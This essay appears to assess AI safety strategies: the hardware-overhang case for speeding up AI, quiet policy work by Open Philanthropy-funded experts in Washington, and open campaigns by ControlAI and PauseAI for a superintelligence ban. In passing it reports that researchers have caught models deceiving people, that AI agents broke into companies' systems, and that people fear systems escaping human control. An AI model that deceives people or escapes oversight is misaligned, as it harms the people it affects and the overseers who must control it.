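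Altman could answer that an overhang consists of unused chips, which won't pile up if companies use each new chip immediately. That might keep progress smooth, but progress would also be faster. He had expected AI to improve slowly after AGI because computing power would be scarce, and he was now trying to end that scarcity.

The investment boom is a better test of this plan than one man's consistency. Ngo's *What just happened?* cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and a finding that the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

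In 2023 Christiano expected the supply of chips to slow AI development. He wrote that AI companies could get one quick boost by buying every available chip, but would then have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more chips, and then for it to build new factories. Factories still take years to build. But the argument requires the chip supply to grow independently of AI companies' demand, and that demand has drawn enormous sums into expanding the supply.

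The boom did reduce the spending overhang. A company that already spends nearly all it can raise cannot multiply its spending a hundredfold in a year, so such a jump has become less likely. Defenders of speeding up can also argue that progress would now be even more abrupt if the boom had started later. Ngo replies that this makes the argument impossible to disprove in practice, because anyone can imagine a history worse than the real one.

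### When people speed up every input

Ngo's main objection is that many people use the argument at once, each choosing an input to speed up and assuming that something else will limit progress later. People have used it to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and wider knowledge of what models can do, which leaves little to limit progress.

People in AI safety have also worked on inputs for other reasons. Some in Washington tried to make it easier for AI researchers to get US visas, and others considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. Situational Awareness, an investment fund, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. One reader did not count the fund as part of the safety field, but another pointed out that its research director used to work at MIRI. Ngo calls the pattern a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever nobody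 in AI safety has decided to work on yet.

Christiano's own estimates support the objection. In a footnote to his 2023 post, he explains that the time given back must average zero across all inputs, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. If speeding up neglected inputs gives back some time later, speeding up others must take some away. He puts the figure for more and better chips well below zero, so by his estimate a plan like Altman's would have brought powerful AI closer and also left less time later.

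Christiano also said he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He thought faster progress would have been good before 2022, but by 2023 further acceleration was probably harmful. So the most careful version of the argument never supported speeding up AI indiscriminately.

In the discussion of Ngo's post, a defender restated the argument more precisely, in terms of how fast AI improves while it is close to being dangerous rather than in a particular year. If early work brings that stage forward, the world will have fewer chips when it comes, so progress through it will be slower. This answers the objection that earlier work just lets people do more later. But the argument fails if early work also makes the chips available sooner, as the money that followed ChatGPT appears to have done.

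### A feedback loop in software

A shortage of chips would slow progress much less if AI systems could improve AI software by themselves. Suppose each threefold improvement in software takes twice as much research effort as the one before. After each improvement, the systems can do three times as much research on the same chips, so the next improvement takes only two-thirds as long. If each improvement took four times as much effort as the last, each would take longer and progress would slow.

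Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* uses a model of this kind and finds that the accelerating case is more likely. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without new chips. Progress would be slowed by the fixed stock of chips, which limits how many experiments can run at once, and by the time needed to train each new generation, which could be months.

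This is a forecast, and the evidence so far covers only its beginning. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That suggests the loop has started to matter, but it doesn't show that the loop would keep going if the supply of chips stopped growing.

If the forecast is right, the hardware version of the argument is much weaker. People who wanted to improve algorithms early were counting on scarce chips to slow progress later. Instead, their improvements would have brought the loop closer, and the scarcity would not stop it. Ngo doesn't expect such an explosion, but he objects that many people in the field, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously even though it undermines the reasons they gave or accepted for going faster. They can still reply that the loop would run more slowly with fewer chips, but that is much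 less reassuring.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reject the hardware argument entirely in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if an AI needs much of the world's computing power at first, it might soon find ways to run a thousand better systems with the same computing power. They see plenty of room for such savings because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

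They also point out that training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so many chips become free at once when training ends. Building AI sooner doesn't remove this overhang. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies at once.

### Experience of AI without stronger models

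The argument works best for the undiscovered abilities of existing models, because people can learn about these without building anything more powerful. This was the main point of Christiano's 2023 post. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of publishing information about what models can do were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. He argued that the companies were already working about as hard as they could, while governments and the wider public had much more to learn.

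Letting people use AI early also had benefits. ChatGPT was probably not the only cause of the political interest in AI safety in 2023, but it is hard to imagine so much interest in a technology that hardly anyone had tried. But the same release also drew billions of dollars into AI. AI Impacts suggests that companies could get part of the benefit while attracting less investment, by sharing unreleased models with safety researchers and showing the public frightening demonstrations, though society probably needs widespread use to prepare fully.

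The argument is also a useful warning to people who want to pause AI, because a limit on the size of training runs can cause a jump if it ends suddenly or if companies find a way round it. Policies that make chips more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't carry the same risk. AI Impacts recommends a gradually rising ceiling on training runs, which would make the catch-up path in the toy example more like the delayed one.

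## Working quietly inside national governments

A government would have to enforce any limit on training runs, and in the late 2010s few officials knew enough about AI to write one. To supply that knowledge, some people who feared AI took jobs in government and at think tanks, or paid for others to take them. Most of them did not campaign in public.

They had good reasons to be quiet. Officials have little time for AI. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, repeats an estimate in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that the average congressional staffer can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Someone with so little time has to rely on experts they trust, and experts who talked about human extinction sounded strange. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most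 academics considered such people "very fringe".

Publicity also seemed riskier than research, because a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that stays in force for decades, while a useless paper just wastes some money. And someone already working in government when a crisis comes can hand a prepared proposal to a minister who suddenly wants one.

For this plan to work, people had to get the jobs, turn their concerns into policy, and see the policy survive the next election.

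### Fellows and think tanks

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which had put its director on OpenAI's board. The grant-maker's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding.

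CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later became head of RAND, a much older think tank that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million, which Matheny could spend as he chose. He spent some of it on training people for technology policy and some on research for policymakers.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technically trained people while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows non-profits to do this. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and another fund belonging to the couple behind Open Philanthropy gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.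 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views. Some of its fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Although the fellows were not lobbyists following instructions, a funder who worries about AI can still hope to change policy by placing knowledgeable people in offices that have none.

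### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government banned companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and restricted sales of the machines that make them. Many people in AI safety supported the controls because they feared what China's army might do with AI.

People from CSET had a part in this. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

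But many people in Washington had wanted to keep chips from China for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. Three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was talking about rivalry between states, not AI escaping control, when he said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

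In October 2023 Matheny told a RAND meeting that the think tank's analyses had "informed new export controls", probably meaning the stricter rules the government had announced that month rather than the 2022 controls. The experts from CSET may well have affected the timing and design of the 2022 controls, but the government would probably have restricted chips in some form without their involvement.

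The alliance with people who wanted to beat China also had a drawback. An official who supports chip controls to win a race has little reason to support slowing down, and in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited China as a reason to reject a pause.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

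A leading AI chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. To reach the main threshold, a company would have had to run about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. The rule therefore probably applied to no model then on sale, but would apply to the next generation.

The most detailed public account of RAND's part in the order comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the commerce committee. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he complained that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023. He also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rule. RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

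Cruz meant this as an accusation, but it is also the best evidence that the quiet strategy worked. The order came six weeks after the testimony, but the White House had been preparing it for months, so the RAND official may partly have been describing ideas already in the draft. Either way, RAND had usable proposals when the government wanted them.

The order gave officials no power to stop a model. Its supporters also knew it might not last. In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn it, and suggested that Congress consider a more permanent measure.

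### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned a task force he had set up that summer into the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for dangerous abilities. The US government announced its own institute. Transformer reports that the British institute recruited leading researchers from AI companies and that other countries copied it.

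Supporters of the quiet strategy can claim only part of the credit for Bletchley. Ian Hogarth, an investor, was the first head of the British task force. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Cautious advisers thought that saying this publicly would put ministers off, but ministers hired him.

### The exposure of the funding network

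About two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists some of the offices. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

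Some early critics wanted more regulation and feared that the fellows would distract Congress with distant dangers when it could be passing rules to restrict companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could work on laws in which their funder had an interest.

This had some basis. Moskovitz did not move his stake in Anthropic to his charity until 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million. The Daily Beast reported that after Biden left office, Buchanan became an adviser to Anthropic and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, took a job there.

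Conservatives soon used the same facts for a different purpose. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing". Cruz told Matheny that the executive order was a plan to control speech. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had left nine months earlier. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, was still making the charge in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025).

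### Secrecy or an election

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting threshold after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for regular reports but never finished it.

Secrecy probably didn't cause the repeal. At a rally in early December 2023, two weeks before Politico reported RAND's part in the order, Trump had promised to repeal it and gave censorship as his reason. When he did, he revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The network was also less secret than Politico suggested, since Open Philanthropy published many of its grants and Horizon listed its fellows on its website.

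Events in Britain also suggest that the US election mattered more. The British institute faced no comparable campaign, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or free speech. Labour had won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By the summer of 2025 ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they were reluctant to get ahead of the Trump administration.

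The exposure probably harmed the people more than the policy. An incoming government might have kept some of its predecessor's experts, but this one already had a reason to distrust them. According to Fortune (2025), Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser, argued that the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence.

Measures did better when other groups also wanted them. The US institute kept testing models for dangers to national security after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist other countries' regulation of American companies.

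The 2022 chip controls outlasted Biden's presidency, though Trump weakened them in December 2025 by agreeing to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to China. That year Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate added the bill to its annual defence legislation, but Congress dropped it from the final version.

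### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks the field funded the wrong kind of work. His group openly asked Congress for a law that would have independent auditors examine the most advanced models and let a new government office block their release. With about six staff on average, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. He was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. The group closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

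That year he used public websites and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and British researchers whose work Americans could use. He calculated that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

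Green-Lowe counted the links between a person's work and a law. An advocate persuades lawmakers, a drafter gives the advocate a bill to show them, a commentator improves the drafter's ideas, and a theorist supplies the commentator with concepts. He argued that the supporting roles are worth paying for only if there are many people to support, just as a crew of 1,000 builders should have a surveyor but two people building houses should both build. He thought most of the field's papers were three or four links away from a law and that there were too few advocates to use them.

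He also thinks safety groups gain nothing by posing as ordinary think tanks. Politicians who believe the pose have no particular reason to call them in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have no reason to trust them.

Green-Lowe stood to gain from this conclusion because he was trying to raise money for advocacy, and he didn't publish his list of names. His former colleague came to believe that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than they first thought. It had hired too quickly, and two founding members left early. The colleague still thinks the field's spending is lopsided, and very roughly estimates that direct advocacy got $20 million of about $800 million a year. Few funders rejected advocacy outright, but most set a very high bar for it because they feared it would polarise the issue. One specialist in government relations suggested that stories like Politico's might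 also have scared donors away. If so, exposing the quiet network also hurt people who were working openly.

The best reply to Green-Lowe is that politicians who suddenly want to act need usable proposals, and RAND had them ready in 2023. An advocate who wins a minister's attention but has no proposal to offer will waste it. This is a good reason to employ people who draft policy, whom Green-Lowe also wants, but it does little to justify paying for so many theorists.

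He prefers laws to executive orders because Congress rarely repeals laws, though it also rarely passes them. Three offices accepted his group's changes to their bills, but none of the bills became law. In 2023 the strategists working quietly inside government got an executive order, which the next president could cancel. The advocates were asking for a law at the time, but nobody was close to passing one.

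### The government's return to AI safety in 2026

The Trump administration began to act on AI safety in 2026, when hardly anyone from the old network was in charge. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies can refuse, and the government gets no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Biden's order forced companies to share information about their models but did not ask for time to test them before release.

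Later that month Lutnick went much further by imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. Green-Lowe's group had spent two years asking Congress for licensing, but Lutnick acted by letter, without a new law, and a later commerce secretary could undo the controls just as easily.

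Events and business interests seem to have driven these decisions more than quiet advisers did. Amazon had taken its worries about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, and Bessent was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration settled its procedure for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published the procedure in September. That month Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would check on them. The binding rules for frontier companies were state laws, which his administration was trying to override.

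People who had taken government jobs early were supposed to matter in a crisis like this. The US institute had survived, and in June its director was holding technical meetings with others in Washington. But its budget was only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The institute had also stopped publishing its reports on how safe AI systems were, and in August Congress began asking why.

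By November the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften findings the industry disliked, while others hoped being closer to Trump would bring the institute more money.

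## Saying it plainly to the public and to lawmakers

Gabriel Alfour designed the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety community*, he divides political work into four steps: get someone's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and give them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, and that the field's think tanks were wrong to act as if it were the hard one. They protected their respectability and avoided ideas outside the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people in politics treat as acceptable. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or of the risk that it might kill everyone. When they learned about the risk, they cared because they wanted to stay alive.

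Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians were not ready for blunt warnings about AI, and some advised it to stick to current issues. Funders kept asking whether it would consider a less awkward project. Alfour blames this on people's fear of sounding extreme and on the friendships and jobs that tied many of them to AI companies. He thinks this delayed the field's warnings to the public by ten years.

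A reader of his essay offered a more sympathetic explanation. The reader found the case for catastrophe fairly solid, but began to doubt their own judgment because so many people considered it absurd. A reliable ban also seemed to require controls on computers, and perhaps on private life, that the reader would hate to live under.

### The case for speaking openly

Holly Elmore, a former animal campaigner who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued in 2023 that a movement needs people both inside and outside institutions. Meat companies make concessions to moderate charities partly because more radical activists might otherwise break into farms and film the conditions. AI safety had many insiders but almost nobody applying pressure from outside. Elmore also thought the public finds it hard to believe in a danger when the people warning about it are helping to build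 it. A demand to pause is easy to understand, and a pause would make companies prove that their products are safe.

She acknowledged that publicity could make the subject partisan. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might turn against it overnight. But she expected AI to become a political issue whatever the field did.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had spent most of its history on technical research. In early 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would come first. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree on an international halt.

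MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thinks many people who understand the danger are too timid when they talk about it. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iranians build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

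Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually fears, which a person can do politely. He thinks someone who believes extinction is likely shouldn't talk about terrorists instead, or argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention, because listeners may sense that the speaker is holding something back. He had given this advice to people drafting a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too bold. Soares thought it had been too timid, but admits the evidence fitted both views.

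Alfour adds a moral argument. He thinks people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that clear, even if silence would get better results. Readers who don't accept this argument still need to know whether plain speech works.

### What the campaigns asked for

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, registered a new AI company in March 2023, the same month the letter was published.

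Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, though they had not signed the pause letter, which asked labs like theirs to stop training more powerful systems for a time.

The sentence was still useful to Alfour, who says he shares it with lawmakers more often than any other evidence because it lets campaigners quote the heads of the companies. He complains that it is getting old and that the people involved have been less explicit since.

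PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful models. Its early protests were small. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI safety advocacy* advertised a day of protest expected to draw hundreds of people across eight countries. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore complains that people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, stayed away from her protests and then dismissed them as small. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an admiring account of the group's conference, describes a well-organised protest that still did more to build solidarity among participants than to attract outside attention.

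In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide stop to advanced AI development. The book's warm reception before publication surprised Soares. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

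The book also met criticism of its substance. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that a book with that title should be full of evidence and wasn't. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint bears on Alfour's theory because a lawmaker who accepts the argument in a half-hour meeting may drop it after an equally short meeting with a critic.

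A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would have no end date, unlike the six-month pause, but it would apply only to superintelligence, so work on ordinary AI products could continue.

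### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started with short campaigns, including one about deepfakes. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone but presents the group's later method as an improvement on such campaigns. Since December 2024, ControlAI staff have written to lawmakers they don't know, asked for a meeting, explained the risk of extinction, and asked each lawmaker to support a public statement.

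Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the group, reported that by March 2026 its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. More than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those it had briefed, had signed its statement. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its website to send their representatives over 160,000 messages.

One employee does the work in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports having briefed over 135 members of the Canadian parliament since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians there now publicly support a similar statement.

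These figures come from ControlAI and its staff, though anyone can check the published names. They show that the experts who said politicians would not listen were wrong. It is less clear how much the signatures mean. The British statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. Its signatories say that specialised AI is beneficial but that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

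*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, offers a useful scale of policymakers' engagement. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people see a big problem. At level 1 they are convinced there is one, at level 2 they are actively working on it, and at level 3 they champion it. Only the second part of ControlAI's statement requires a view about superintelligence. Someone at level 0 could sign the first part, and a Labour MP could sign the third out of loyalty to the party's manifesto.

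A critic of Alfour's essay tested this. Of the 112 supporters at the time, the critic counted 35 in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic then searched for what five of them, picked at random, had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. The others had said nothing or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres' effect on the climate. That same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so 35 signatures may not be hard to get. Alfour replied that he had only meant to show that lawmakers would listen to warnings about extinction.

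### A comparison with eight British campaigns

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this connection and named no funder. They let ControlAI comment on a draft and took their data on the group from its reports and staff.

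The study covered well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and subject. For each, it recorded how many people signed up, how long that took, how many staff worked on parliament, and what advantages the campaign had at the start. ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months with about three people briefing British politicians. That is 94 a year, or 31 per staff member. The study ranks this among the fastest and most efficient results in the group.

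Two of the eight comparisons don't help much, because Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. The 125 include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and about 47 members of the House of Lords, while some rival campaigns counted only MPs. The table gives the study's figures for the most comparable campaigns, along with a rate calculated for MPs alone.

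| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | Staff working on parliament | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | about 46 | 16 months | about 3 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | about 118 |

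By this measure ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The measure is a little unfair to ControlAI, whose staff also spent time on peers and on the smaller legislatures. They also started with no contacts and a subject few politicians knew. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had about 200,000 people writing letters for it. ControlAI's result is respectable for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but it does not stand out as much as the study suggests.

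According to the study, ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures. Nearly all the other signatures came from staff contacting lawmakers directly.

The paper recommends giving ControlAI more money, though it acknowledges that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge helped bring about the Brexit referendum. Both had large public followings, which ControlAI is only beginning to build.

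### From signatures to laws

The British campaign has gone beyond collecting signatures. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour's critic was unimpressed, since the Lords have little power and debate several subjects a day. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's signatories, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

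By September Sobel was proposing an outright ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and that the government called it the wrong approach. ControlAI's much milder statement had 93 signatures from MPs and peers in May. So a fair number of British politicians will sign a demanding proposal, which counts against the view that they sign only because doing so has no downside for them.

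The most ambitious bill in the United States also came that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September.

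*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

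Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

The definition is very broad. A regulator could argue that models already on sale match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and researchers have repeatedly caught models deceiving people. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but a company could not rely on that. Campaigners who want to stop only future superintelligence may find that the bill also covers products their supporters use every day.

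Sanders and Casar used the companies' own pledges to argue for their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and similar promises by Meta and OpenAI, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them. Anthropic had dropped its promise by then, but lawmakers could still quote it.

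Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Elmore had predicted that a radical demand would make moderate ones look more reasonable. The bill may be having that effect, but Congress hasn't passed the moderate proposals either.

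None of these British and American proposals to restrain superintelligence has become law. This is the most serious objection to plain advocacy so far, though the effort is young. ControlAI has been briefing lawmakers for two years, and the Big Ask took three and a half years to get its law, with far more staff and a more familiar subject. But if superintelligence could arrive within a year, as Christiano fears, a campaign making normal progress could still succeed too late.

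### What the polls measure

American opinion favours the campaigners, at least on general questions. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC research centre in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China.

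Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

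These answers support moderate regulation more than a ban. A person can be concerned about human survival without expecting a catastrophe or changing their vote. The polls also don't show whether people would accept a ban if it meant giving up benefits such as better medical tools. An older question did include a tradeoff. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The essay considers why so little law has followed, and argues against opening with extinction when talking to the public.

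Sceptics say campaigners deserve little credit for this mood, which they attribute to people's fears for their jobs and to news of AI agents breaking into companies. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing work to self-driving lorries. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears of systems escaping human control, and Sanders's office listed the summer's incidents when it announced his bill.

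Neither the incidents nor ControlAI's briefings can have created the majority that wanted AI slowed down, because that majority existed before both. In the week after the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities got 51% when it repeated the poll.

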